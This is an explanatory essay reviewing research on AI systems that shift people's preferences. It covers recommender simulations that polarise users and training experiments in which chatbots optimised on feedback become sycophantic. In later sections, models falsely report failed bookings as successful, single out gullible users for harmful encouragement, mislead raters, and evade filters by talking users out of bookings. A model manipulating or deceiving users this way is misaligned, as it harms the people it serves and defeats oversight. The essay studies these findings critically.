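Franklin and colleagues object to relying instead on what a person would want with full information, a calm mind and plenty of time. They argue that this ideal is itself a meta-preference that not everyone shares, since some people feel that their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives. The ideal is also hard to apply, because nobody is ever in that state to be asked.

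### When the changed person approves

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the idea of nudges, proposed that a government could test whether a nudge was legitimate by asking whether people approved of it "as judged by themselves". *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) discusses a concern that L. A. Paul and Sunstein later raised about this test. Some nudges lead to experiences that change a person's values, and she then approves of the nudge only because it changed her.

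Philosophers call a preference "adaptive" when a person forms it to fit the situation she is already in. *nudges and incomplete preferences* (2022) describes someone who drifts into being a lawyer and only then comes to prefer it. The preference may be sincere, but the lawyer is less autonomous because something external settled the choice. Still, ignoring all approval of this kind would be a mistake, because most people who are glad of their education judge it by standards that the education gave them.

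Pettigrew's broader view, set out in *choosing for changing selves i*, is that someone deciding whether to become a parent is deciding for a collective of past, present and future selves, and owes each of them some weight. A weighted average is a simple way to do this. For the woman in the example, it requires one further rating, that of her old life by each changed self. Suppose that both would give it a 3. With a weight of 0.7 on the present self and 0.3 on the changed one, the totals are:

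stay the same = 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 3 = 5.1

accept the unwanted change = 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 8 = 3.8

learn to love opera = 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 9 = 6.2

The average permits opera and blocks the unwanted change, as does any weight on the present self between about 0.56 and 0.86. But if the system worked on her more thoroughly, until she gave the new life a 10 and the old one a 0, the unwanted change would score 4.4 and staying the same would score 4.2. The more completely a system changes someone, the better it does by this measure. Weighing one's future selves may be a good way for a person to choose, but it is a risky target for a machine that can shape those selves.

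### Eight objectives compared

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement learning task as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a reward function that scores each step. The system looks for a policy, meaning a way of choosing actions, with the highest expected total score. Carroll and colleagues add a second thing that can change, the person's cognitive state, θ. It covers whatever affects her evaluations, including beliefs and moods as well as preferences, because current methods for learning what people want can't cleanly separate these. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, and the system's actions can move the person from one θ to another. The total to maximise is

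R_θ(step 1) + R_θ(step 2) + …

and a designer has to decide which θ should score each step.

Their main example is Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. He scores a step at 10 if the system leaves him alone and at −100 if it shows him conspiracy material. Seeing it once turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores a step at 100 if he sees more of it and at −100 if he doesn't. Suppose the designer scores each step by Bob's preferences at the time. Over two steps, converting him scores −100 + 100 = 0 and leaving him alone scores 20. Over three steps, the totals are 100 and 30, and converting him remains the best policy over any longer period.

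Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She hates the nudge when she is tired, but it energises her, and then she is glad of it. Carroll and colleagues give her case the same numbers as Bob's.

The table shows what a system would do under each of the eight objectives if Bob starts as a sceptic, Diana starts tired and Derek starts as a would-be poet.

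| Objective | Whose ratings count | Convert Bob? | Nudge Diana? | Push Derek into poetry? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The self at each moment | Yes | Yes | No |
| Final reward | The self at the end | Yes | Yes | Yes, until the last step |
| Initial reward | The self at the start | No | No | Yes |
| Natural shifts | The selves the person would have had without the system | No | No | Yes |
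| Constrained real-time | The self at each moment, with no departure from the natural path allowed | No | No | No |
| Myopic | The current self, looking one step ahead | No | No | Yes |
| Privileged | One self that the designer picks | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick |
| ParetoUD | Every self the person could become | No | No | No |

Most of these objectives permit influence that somebody has good reason to object to. The two that never permit influence seem too cautious, since they also leave Diana on the couch. Carroll and colleagues devised ParetoUD, which allows a policy only if every self the person could become expects it to be at least as good as inaction. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that can't be improved for any self without making things worse for another. In four of their five examples, it chooses inaction.

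The exception is an odd case in which Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but always falls one short of his target. The system can raise his target to three by making him anxious about dehydration, so that he drinks two. Under ParetoUD, the system should do this, and Carroll and colleagues mark the result as hard to assess.

The columns for Bob and Diana are necessarily identical, so no formula that uses only these numbers can support nudging Diana but leaving Bob alone. A designer who thinks that is right has to bring in a judgement from outside the numbers.

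A defender of real-time reward could reply that if Bob's numbers are right, converting him is best, and that if this seems wrong, his original self should have objected more strongly than −100. But the converted Bob could then raise his own score, and the two could keep giving more extreme scores forever. The reply also assumes that scores from different selves share a common scale and can meaningfully be added up over time. Philosophers dispute both assumptions.

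These toy cases show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail with real people. The model also assumes that the designer knows every self's ratings, which no company does. Carroll and colleagues think this strengthens their conclusion, because the difficulty remains even with perfect knowledge. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change without a theory of which wishes count. Acceptable assistance may therefore be possible even if no policy is best.

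### A budget for influence

In a 2026 reply to this work, Kanwal and Tran object that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing. The examples support their complaint about caution, but they overstate the case slightly when they attribute this caution to inaction always passing the test, since ParetoUD selects something better whenever every self agrees on it.

Their alternative lets a system pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being within several constraints. One is that the person at the end should not look back and prefer some readily available alternative. Taken alone, this has the weakness of all later approval, and the converted Bob would pass. Another constraint limits influence directly. At each step t, it measures the distance d between the preferences expected with the system and those expected under a baseline, and it caps the sum:

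d(step 1) + d(step 2) + … ≤ B

It also limits how much the system can change a person at any single step. A system with a small budget B can't change people so much that they come to approve of the result. But the budget limits only the size of a change, not its direction, so learning to love opera could use up as much of it as becoming a conspiracy theorist.

Those two cases can be separated by a further constraint, that the system must not increase factual error in the beliefs on which preferences depend. This protects Bob if the theories are false, and still allows the opera lover's preferences to change. It would not prevent a change that involved no false belief. Kanwal and Tran leave open the distance measure, the size of the budget and the baseline, and say that such choices carry moral commitments.

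### Judging how the change came about

Bob and Diana may also differ in how they come to change, which their ratings don't record. Ammann judges the legitimacy of a change in someone's values by how it happens. The change is illegitimate, on this account, if the person can't direct the process and correct its course, or if something significantly impedes their ability to do so. A woman who buys opera tickets out of curiosity and can leave at the interval easily passes this test, whether or not opera is worth loving. The test also applies to systems without malice. Ammann imagines an AI assistant that gets better at predicting its user's wishes by narrowing his tastes until he always wants a burger and fries.

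Ammann holds that when a recommender company has the power to steer a whole population's values, the resulting changes are illegitimate, because users played no meaningful part in them and the design made it harder to turn back. This seems too sweeping. Someone who discovers opera in a feed, then reads about it and goes to performances, has played a considerable part in the change. The test also works poorly for Alice, who can still correct course by ordering a salad whenever she likes, but whose reason for doing so the assistant has removed.

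In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Ammann adds that AI systems should not prevent legitimate changes either. This counts against the initial-state baseline and matters for the data developers use to train models. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) considers people whose moral preferences shift over time. If their later answers reflect more settled views, developers could give those answers more weight. If the answers merely fluctuate, methods that tolerate noise would work better. If someone has stopped considering all the information, there is a case for ignoring the change. Developers need to know why the answers changed to choose among these approaches.

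Franklin and colleagues want a new field, "preference science", to answer such questions. Their preliminary framework connects preferences with behaviour, a person's skills and the setting in which the person chooses. These can all shape preferences and affect one another. For example, a feed that puts opera clips at the top changes the setting. Watching the clips makes the music easier to follow, and people tend to like what they find easy, so they watch more. Research could estimate how much each link contributes, and therefore what a person would probably have wanted under a different feed. The natural-shift baseline depends on such an estimate.

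The proposal is a research programme, and it treats causal knowledge alone as unlikely to show which changes are permissible. It therefore also relies on people's meta-preferences and their preferences about how their preferences change. A company could ask users about these before showing them anything, so that its system couldn't influence the answers. But it would then hold them to their first answers, and some of them will have good reasons to change their minds.

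## Why training on human reactions can reward changing the human

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues in *Human Compatible* (2019) that training can reward a system for changing people's preferences. He says a social media algorithm trained to maximise clicks can get more of them by making users more predictable, though its designers might expect it to find the posts each user already likes. He thinks people with extreme political views are easier to predict, and that the algorithm therefore learns to push users towards extremes.

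Russell says this has already happened, and counts the resurgence of fascism among its consequences. He told the New Statesman that these algorithms aren't particularly intelligent but have learned to modify the user's mind. In an interview with the World Economic Forum (2022), he said that hundreds of nudges a day can move someone's beliefs and preferences "a long way". His claim that training rewards changing the user can be tested with simple arithmetic, but his claim that deployed systems have learned to do this needs evidence from those systems.

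### A two-step example

Suppose a feed shows a user one video at a time and earns a point for each click. She clicks on a gardening video with probability 0.5 each time. She clicks on the first video about a political feud with probability 0.4, but seeing it raises the probability to 0.8 for later ones.

A system that counts only the next click shows A, because 0.5 is more than 0.4. Over two steps, the expected totals are:

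A, then A = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0

B, then B = 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2

Showing one of each gives 0.9 clicks in either order, so a system trained on the two-step total shows B twice. This loses a tenth of a click now but gains more later, although nobody told the system to change her tastes. The same reasoning applies to a chatbot trained on users' ratings over many conversations.

If seeing B raises the later probability only to 0.55, showing B twice earns 0.95, and A is again the better choice. Over two steps, the incentive exists only if exposure raises the probability above 0.6. But a weaker effect can be enough over a longer period. With the 0.55 figure, the two plans tie at 1.5 after three steps, and after four B earns 2.05 to A's 2.0. Carroll and colleagues made a similar point in their 2023 paper on manipulation, saying that a recommender can't addict anyone in a single step, but one trained over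 many steps might.

Engineers often use a discount factor, γ, to control how much future rewards count. It is a number between 0 and 1, and a reward is multiplied by it once for each step of delay. In the original two-step example, B has the higher discounted total only if γ is above one third. A system with a γ of zero is called "myopic" because it ignores everything after the next reaction.

The user in the example may click more on B because she has become angrier about politics or because she has discovered a series she enjoys. The totals would be the same in either case. A feed full of political feuds also doesn't prove that Russell's mechanism is at work. If she had clicked on B with probability 0.6 from the start, a myopic system would have shown her B too, and might have changed her just as much.

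### Finding the incentive in a diagram

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) shows exactly when a causal influence diagram allows such an incentive. Arrows in the diagram show what affects what, a square stands for the system's decision, and a diamond stands for its reward. An arrow into the square shows information the system has when it decides. The method does not require knowing the probabilities.

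Their diagram of a recommender system has a square for the posts it shows and a diamond for clicks. In words, the arrows run as follows:

- posts → clicks
- posts → the user's opinions after seeing them → clicks
- the user's original opinions → her later opinions
- the user's original opinions → the system's model of her → posts

Designers want the system to get clicks by choosing posts that suit the user. Russell worries that it could also get them by showing her posts that change her opinions, and therefore what she later clicks on.

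Everitt and colleagues say that a system has an "instrumental control incentive" over a variable if controlling it is a means to more reward. Their test keeps the system's best plan fixed and changes only that variable, giving it the value it would have had under a different decision. If the expected reward changes, the incentive exists. In the two-step example, the best plan shows B twice and earns 1.2. If the user still sees B twice but has the tastes she would have had after seeing A, she clicks on the second B with probability 0.4 and the total falls to 0.8, so the system has an incentive to control her tastes. In the version with 0.55, the best plan shows A twice. Her taste for B doesn't affect that plan's total, so the system has no such incentive.

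Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows this kind of incentive exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the decision, through the variable, to the reward. The user's later opinions lie on such a chain, but her original opinions don't, because the system can't change what she thought before it acted. Both versions of the two-step example have the same diagram, yet only one contains the incentive. A diagram can therefore show whether an incentive is possible, but not how strong it is.

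Training can reward a system for changing a person's opinions or interests even if the system doesn't represent them. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, imagine two students who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. The first is interested in politics, while the second clicked because he saw his friends in the cover photographs. Their records are identical, but the first is more likely to click on an article about national politics because of her interest. What she reads may also change that interest.

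Kasirzadeh and Evans call this "user tampering", and distinguish the possibility of learning it from doing it. A recommender exploits user tampering if it sometimes recommends something other than what it would have learned to recommend if recommendations never changed anyone's preferences. A system that learned to show B in the two-step example would meet this definition, because it would have learned to show A if recommendations didn't affect preferences.

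### What happened in simulations

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studied whether a system trained to maximize only immediate reward could still learn to change people. The paper calls an incentive "hidden" if training doesn't lead the system to act on it, even though doing so would improve the system's performance. Training only on immediate reward, known as myopic training, is meant to hide the incentive to influence users.

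Krueger and colleagues tested this with a small game. At each step, a learner that cooperates loses half a point immediately but gains a full point at the next step. A learner trained to maximize only its immediate reward should never cooperate, and with ordinary training almost none did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, learners often cooperated. No individual learner was trained to look ahead, but those that happened to cooperate could have higher scores at selection time and so be copied.

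Making a learner myopic did not always stop it from cooperating, even without selection. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action by trial and error, cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs, even though it gave future rewards no weight. A learner that is cooperating now has usually just cooperated, so it counted the reward earned by its previous action towards the estimated value of the present one.

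Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. They assumed that seeing a topic makes users more interested in it, and that users return more often if they like what they see. Population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. When recommenders of equal accuracy were compared, it caused more change than ordinary training only among those that were right more than 60 per cent of the time. The assumptions made some change inevitable, so the important result is that population-based training increased it.

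In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a recommender makes 30 recommendations to a user, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user initially clicks on left-wing articles with probability 0.4 and on the others with probability 0.1. The simulation assumes that seeing articles from the opposing side makes partisans more attached to their own side. This assumption greatly simplifies a finding from research on social media.

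A Q-learning recommender learned a three-phase strategy for left-wing and right-wing users. It used roughly the first quarter of the session to identify which side the user was on. In the second quarter, it mostly showed articles from the opposing side, which the user seldom clicked on. In the second half, it showed the now more partisan user articles from their own side. It used the same strategy on partisan users who were not in its training. It showed centrists, whom it couldn't polarise, what they liked.

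A crude strategy of choosing sources at random for ten steps and then keeping to the most successful one earned similar rewards. Tampering therefore added little reward, yet the recommender learned to do it in repeated training runs. Kasirzadeh and Evans used a form of Q-learning that provably converges on the best strategy in such a problem. Their result shows what an ideal learner would do with these simulated users, but it is weaker evidence about the approximate methods that companies use.

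*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) uses more flexible simulated users. Each user's preferences are a direction on a circle, and users gradually move towards preferences that they expect the feed to satisfy. Users whose preferences lie in some parts of the circle choose less randomly, so a recommender can get more engagement from them. A long-horizon recommender drove users strongly towards one of these parts, and a myopic one pulled them the same way, but less.

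Carroll and colleagues scored each recommender on engagement. They then scored the same choices by the preferences users began with, and by the preferences users would have developed with a random feed. They also trained recommenders on an objective that included all three scores, which penalises a recommender for moving users' preferences away from either of those two sets.

| Recommender | Engagement | By starting preferences | By preferences under a random feed |
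|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender without a penalty scored best on engagement alone, but its choices were worth almost nothing when judged by the preferences users started with.

### Attempts to remove the incentive

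The simplest remedy is to make the system myopic, but Krueger and colleagues showed experimentally that the incentive can return if engineers select between models, even when each model is trained on immediate reactions. They tried to prevent this with "context swapping", which moves each learner to a different group of users at every step so that it doesn't benefit from changes it caused. This worked well in the small game but failed in the news simulation. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, later found that swapping slowed learning at first, which reduced drift, but eventually made the recommenders more accurate and led to more drift.

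Making a system myopic also gives up the benefits of looking ahead. A learner may dislike a language course on the first day but love it by the third month. A system that counts only the next click has no incentive to recommend that course.

Another approach changes the reward so it no longer depends on the user's altered opinions. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding a recommender for the clicks that a separate model predicts the original user would make. In the two-step example, that model would give B a probability of 0.4 both times, and B's total of 0.8 would lose to A's 1.0. The model has to be trained carefully, because ordinary click records include the effects of earlier posts. Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that if a user develops an interest in politics on her own, a system that relies on an old model of her will keep showing her too little of it.

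Farquhar and colleagues generalise the idea. They call something, such as a person's political beliefs, "delicate" if it is hard to say what it should be and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. Their path-specific objective scores each action by its effects on reward, leaving out any effects that come from changing the delicate thing. In their example, a robot is fetching an ice cream. The short path is worth 10 points, but a person is standing in the way, and the long path is worth only 1 because the ice cream melts. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. An agent with a path-specific objective evaluates its options as if the person will stay put, so it gains nothing by pushing and goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, it takes the short path. A recommender trained in this way could similarly respond when a user's tastes changed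 for reasons other than its own influence.

In the news simulation, this method reduced the drift in users' interests without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and added less than 15 per cent to training time. But it didn't stop the drift, and even random recommendations caused some. An accurate recommender often shows people the same topics, and the simulated users grew fonder of whatever they saw. A path-specific objective gives a system no incentive to change users' opinions or to preserve them, so it is safe only if those opinions can withstand unintended influence. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs might be stable enough, because many different sources influence people. This needs testing, and the answer may differ between people.

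The method is also hard to apply to real users. When there is more than one step, even experiments can't generally isolate the effect that passes through one route unless researchers add assumptions or use a simulation. Designers also have to choose a default for how opinions would have developed, which brings back the problem of choosing a baseline.

The penalty used by Carroll and colleagues applies to the changes themselves, so in principle it can also restrain accidental influence. In their simulation it reduced the long-horizon recommender's engagement by about 30 per cent, enough to matter to a company. It can also penalise changes that users would welcome, since it applies to any large departure from the comparison.

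Because companies can't observe preferences, the penalty would have to rely on estimates. Carroll and colleagues tested this by training a model on records of what simulated users had seen and chosen. The model ranked the recommenders correctly but overrated the most manipulative one, the long-horizon recommender without a penalty, estimating the sum of its three scores at 8.91 when it was actually 6.33. A system trained hard against such a model might find strategies that the model wrongly rates as harmless.

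Kasirzadeh and Evans propose using long-horizon learning to serve other parties, such as the creators of posts, and a separate component without it to represent the user. They didn't test this, and the long-horizon component might still be rewarded for changing the creators' audience.

### Do deployed systems act on the incentive?

The simulations give the least support to Russell's strongest claim, which is about real feeds. All three are built so that recommendations can change users. Carroll and colleagues, who include Russell, say they chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to change users, and that not every real setting will have this property. They also acknowledge that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice.

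A sceptic can add that changing someone's tastes is slow, while showing her something she already likes works immediately, and that the benefit of a changed taste may be too small to detect among everything else that affects her clicks. This objection is persuasive for an individual user, but weaker for a platform with millions of users, because averaging over them reveals very small effects.

Many deployed systems also don't look far ahead. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Learned Ranking Function*, report that most deployed rankers, including those at Meta, Pinterest and Kuaishou, still use hand-designed formulas like the weighted sum described earlier. If the predictions in the formula concern only immediate reactions, each score is myopic. But engineers adjust the weights, often with automated searches, and test new versions on live users. If they keep the version that brings the most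 people back after two months, they are selecting for effects that last two months. This resembles the selection in Krueger and colleagues' experiments, though choosing between a few versions is much weaker selection than repeatedly copying the best of a large population.

Some large platforms now train for longer-term results directly. Wu and colleagues describe a reinforcement learning system that YouTube introduced on its Watch page and then on its Home and Shorts pages. It estimates each video's "lift", meaning how much more future satisfaction to expect if the user clicks on the video than if she leaves the page without clicking on anything. It then ranks videos by

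score = probability of a click / (probability of a click + probability of leaving) × lift

The future satisfaction in this formula includes any that results from a change in the user. The first version of the system raised YouTube's measure of long-term satisfaction by 0.21 per cent, and an improved model of clicking added 0.66 per cent. The system learns from the past few days of use and has about 10,000 adjustable numbers, which is tiny by current standards. It is unlikely to contain an elaborate plan to change anyone's politics, but it could learn that some kinds of video tend to lead to more viewing later.

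*RecoMind* (2025) reports that in a test on a video platform with 40 million users, a system trained on whole sessions produced 15.81 per cent more views of at least ten seconds than one that looked a single step ahead. Gains over longer periods can be much smaller. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes how the Chinese company Kuaishou trained a system to build lasting relationships between viewers and creators. In a test on a fifth of the users of its short-video feed, average watch time rose by 0.131 per cent and weekly retention by 0.021 per cent. Kuaishou considers the retention gain highly significant because it represents so many people.

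Pinterest has found a way to train its recommender for longer-term behaviour without full reinforcement learning. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a two-month test, with about 12 million users in each group, of a ranker trained to predict whether people would return to images they had saved. Clicks on such return visits rose by 0.95 to 1.42 per cent. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), Wang, Ryzner and colleagues explain why Pinterest doesn't simply train on whether users come back. Return visits are rare and delayed, and it is hard to tell which recommendation caused them. Reinforcement learning also needs a lot of data and must choose from an enormous number of possible recommendations.

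Wang and colleagues instead looked for behaviour within a visit that predicts later use. They studied people who had used Pinterest on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4 per cent of them used it on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. Saving images and exploring a subject in depth predicted this change well, but skimming many subjects did not once the researchers allowed for how much people had seen. Pinterest now credits a recommendation with the saves and downloads that follow it as the user moves from one related image to the next, a path its researchers call a "rabbit hole". It has deployed rewards of this kind in the home feed, related images, search and notifications.

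This makes the line between short-term prediction and long-term training less clear. If seeing an item changes a user's interests, a model that only predicts what she will do afterwards will include the effects of that change in its prediction. In the two-step example, a ranker that credited B with both clicks would give it 1.2, as a reinforcement learning system would. The sceptic's point about short-term prediction is therefore weaker than it was when Russell's book appeared.

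These papers report results on use and satisfaction, which don't show whether users' preferences changed. A company could begin to find out by giving both test groups the same feed after the test ends. If the groups still chose different things, the ranker would have had a lasting effect on their choices, and the company could ask users whether they were happy with that effect.

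## Training experiments with simulated users

Outside researchers can train a small chatbot and read everything it writes to see whether it learns to change people, whereas they can't retrain YouTube's ranker. Since 2024, several research groups have taken a language model that anyone can download and rewarded it for winning approval, sales or votes. A second language model usually plays the people who give that approval. These experiments can show that ordinary training methods produce manipulative behaviour without anyone asking for it, but not how often this happens in products, because the researchers decide which users the model interacts with and what those users reward.

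### How ratings produce sycophancy

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon and asks whether that's right. The chatbot could agree, or it could explain that the wall is far too narrow to see from that distance. If 60 per cent of raters choose the agreeing answer, perhaps because it sounds friendlier or because they believe the same myth, that answer scores about 0.41 points more than the correction under the reward-model formula given earlier.

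Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse what training does with such a gap. In their idealised version, with only these two answers available,

odds of agreeing after training = odds before × e^(β × gap)

where β measures how hard training pushes towards high scores. If the chatbot agreed 20 per cent of the time before training, its odds of agreeing were 0.25. With a β of 1 it ends up agreeing 27 per cent of the time, with a β of 5 it agrees 65 per cent of the time, and with a β of 10 it agrees 94 per cent of the time. Raters with a mild preference for agreement can therefore produce a chatbot that almost always agrees. If only 40 per cent of them had chosen the agreeing answer, a β of 5 would have cut agreement to 3 per cent. The starting point matters too. A chatbot that agreed with the myth once in a thousand times would still do so less than 1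 per cent of the time at a β of 5.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models give higher scores to replies that agree with a user's mistake than to replies that correct it. For each factual question, in which the user suggested a wrong answer, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies and scored them with the reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. The researchers then had a chatbot write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the chatbot wrote more replies per question, the selected replies became more sycophantic on the questions where agreement had scored higher, and less sycophantic on the rest.

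They also conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person asking the question also rates the reply, since a user with a mistaken belief is likely to reward a chatbot for agreeing. They didn't test this, but the possibility is a reason to look closely at training on users' own ratings.

### Rewarding a chatbot for users' approval

The main experiment of that kind is by Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already given safety training, and put it in four settings:

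- In therapy conversations, users describe a temptation such as gambling or theft and want encouragement.
- In booking conversations, users ask for a flight, hotel, restaurant or event booking, but the booking tool fails. The users can't see the error.
- In advice conversations, users are unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking.
- In political conversations, users reveal their opinions in the way they ask a question.

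A simulated user rated each reply from 1 to 10. Llama-3-8B-Instruct also simulated the user, except in the advice setting, which used GPT-4o-mini. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which needs only such good and bad labels, to make the first kind of reply more likely and the second kind less likely. The updated model held new conversations, and the researchers repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped rising.

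Before training, the model behaved well except in some of the advice conversations. Within a few rounds of training, it became harmful. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling habit considers selling medicine from her shop to buy lottery tickets. The trained model called this a temporary loan and advised her to watch the inventory so that nobody would notice. In the booking setting, it learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. In the advice setting, it left out the drawbacks of risky choices, and in the political setting it endorsed even extreme views. Training had the same effect on Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, more than three times the size of the Llama model.

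### Singling out a few users

In those runs every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which Williams and colleagues concede is unrealistic for therapy. They therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population. A background note described some users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and only these users rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when they made up only 2 per cent of the population, the model learned to give them harmful encouragement and everyone else proper advice.

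Training can teach a model to target susceptible users even if they are only 2% of all users, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose susceptible users rate harmful encouragement 9 and sound advice 5, while other users rate them 2 and 8. Encouraging everyone earns an average of 2.14, and giving everyone sound advice earns 7.94. A model that encourages only the susceptible users and gives the rest sound advice earns 8.02, so training favours telling the two groups apart. A company that tracked only the average would barely notice the difference of 0.08.

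The word "gullible" might have made susceptible users too easy to identify, so the researchers tried other clues, this time with equal numbers of both kinds of user. In one version the only clue was a favourite colour, red for susceptible users and blue for the rest, and the model learned to exploit it even faster. In another, both kinds of user began with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only by how the conversation developed. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with susceptible users and 20 per cent of those with the others. A model that is less able to tell the two kinds of user apart therefore also harms people who never rewarded it for doing so.

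### Fixes that backfired

Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety examples into the training data, but even when these made up three quarters of the data, the harmful behaviour fell only slightly. They also used GPT-4o-mini to find and remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but the model could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that the filter missed. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York. This is harder to detect than a false confirmation, which the user would discover on arrival.

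Standard tests would have missed much of this. The trained models often did no worse than the original on benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language, and when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, there was no difference. Adding safety examples to the training improved the scores but did not eliminate the behaviour. The researchers also had one model write private reasoning before replying. It nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, although its training had not involved written reasoning. Such text may not reflect how a model arrives at its reply, so it is weak evidence about intent.

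Parts of the set-up are artificial. The booking tool always fails, and in the advice setting the risky choice always turns out well for the user in the short run. Williams and colleagues argue that their result matters as long as a small share of real people reward harmful responses, which is plausible. But they picked the four settings because they expected harmful behaviour to emerge there. In a product, such conversations would probably be a small fraction of the data, and real ratings would be noisier. The experiment also provides little evidence about the long-term incentives that worry Russell. When the researchers tried conversations of up to ten steps, training became unstable and the models behaved no worse than with one or two steps.

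### Convincing raters of wrong answers

Williams and colleagues expect paid raters to be harder to exploit than users, because the model usually knows nothing about the person who will rate it. But raters still make mistakes. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used real people to test whether ordinary RLHF teaches a model to exploit those mistakes. They trained a version of Llama 2 to choose between two answers to a question about a long story and argue for its choice. Then 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In a parallel test, ten students had ten minutes to check programs written by another model.

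After the models were trained, people approved their answers about the stories 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points more often, depending on the reward model, and their programs 14.3 points more often. The answers and programs were hardly more likely to be correct. With one of the reward models, the share of wrong answers about the stories that people accepted rose from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent. The model that answered questions had learned to invent evidence or cherry-pick it from the stories, and the model that wrote programs had learned to write code that passed simple tests but was hard to read.

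Other researchers often cited this as a natural case of RLHF producing deception. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll then inspected the code for *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that the training software had cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 per cent of the questions were unanswerable from the remaining text. The reward model was never given the stories, so the model being trained could learn only to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full text and switched to Llama 3.1, which can read much longer passages, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent and the misleading pattern disappeared. The pattern did not return when they shortened the stories again, so the choice of model or other changes to the set-up also mattered.

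They reran only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the human judgements. Wen and colleagues defend the missing information as realistic, since people who rate answers can't check everything. That is true of raters, but a developer is unlikely to train a model on questions the model can't answer. The 2024 result is better evidence of what RLHF does when nothing in training distinguishes true answers from false ones than of what it does by default. The critique doesn't affect the findings on user ratings. Carroll co-wrote both the user-ratings study and the critique, which accepts that optimising for users' feedback has already produced misleading behaviour in real products.

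### Competing for customers, voters and followers

Companies and campaigns that use language models want sales and votes, not high ratings for a conversation. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 characters, who compared two messages at a time and gave their reasons. The researchers trained each model on the messages that most of the audience preferred, and in one version also trained it to predict the audience's reasons. They told the models to stay truthful throughout.

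The headline figure is a 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation on social media. The table gives the underlying rates, measured as the percentage of messages GPT-4o flagged, for the version that included the audience's reasons.

| Flagged behaviour | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
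| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

Most rates rose, but not by much in absolute terms, and Llama's social media posts became more accurate. Qwen's misrepresentation rose by about four pitches in a thousand. People who checked the flags mostly agreed with them, but they looked at only 20 messages per behaviour, too few to rule out an error rate as large as some of these changes. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, income and similar facts instead of life stories. Misrepresentation and populism rose again, while on average election disinformation didn't change and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

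They tested one result on real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 per cent. Simulated customers had preferred them 55.9 per cent of the time, so the gain in appeal carried over to people. The test doesn't show that deception caused the gain, because GPT-4o had flagged fewer than 3 per cent of the trained model's descriptions.

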